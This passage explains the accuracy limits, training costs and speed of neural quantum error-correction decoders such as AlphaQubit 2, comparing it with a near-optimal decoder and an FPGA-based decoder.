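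Extra training can't improve accuracy much when a decoder is already close to optimal. In simulations of the surface code, Senior and colleagues found AlphaQubit 2 nearly as accurate as Libra, a slower, near-optimal decoder. On real data from Willow, AlphaQubit 2 did better than Libra but only about as well as the original AlphaQubit. Even a perfect decoder makes some mistakes, because different errors can produce the same failed checks. Only better qubits or a larger code can reduce those mistakes.

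More training compute has more room to improve accuracy in large colour codes, an alternative to the surface code that is harder to decode. At distance 27, even three AlphaQubit 2 networks working together fell short of the estimated best accuracy, and Senior and colleagues note that training is more difficult and expensive at that size. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* also lists training costs that rise with code size as a drawback of neural decoders in general.

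More chips can also increase speed. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a network trained to decode separate stretches of time whose results combine directly, so several processors can share the work. Small codes don't need a data centre. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), a neural network on a reprogrammable chip took 124 nanoseconds to decode a distance-3 code, and the whole loop from measurement to correction took 550 nanoseconds. AlphaQubit 2 keeps up with the stream of checks, but each answer can arrive up to 500 microseconds late, which matters when the next operation depends on it.

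A group without a quantum processor can do the first stage of AlphaQubit 2's training with simulations alone. The other two stages require measurements from the particular chip whose errors the group wants to correct.
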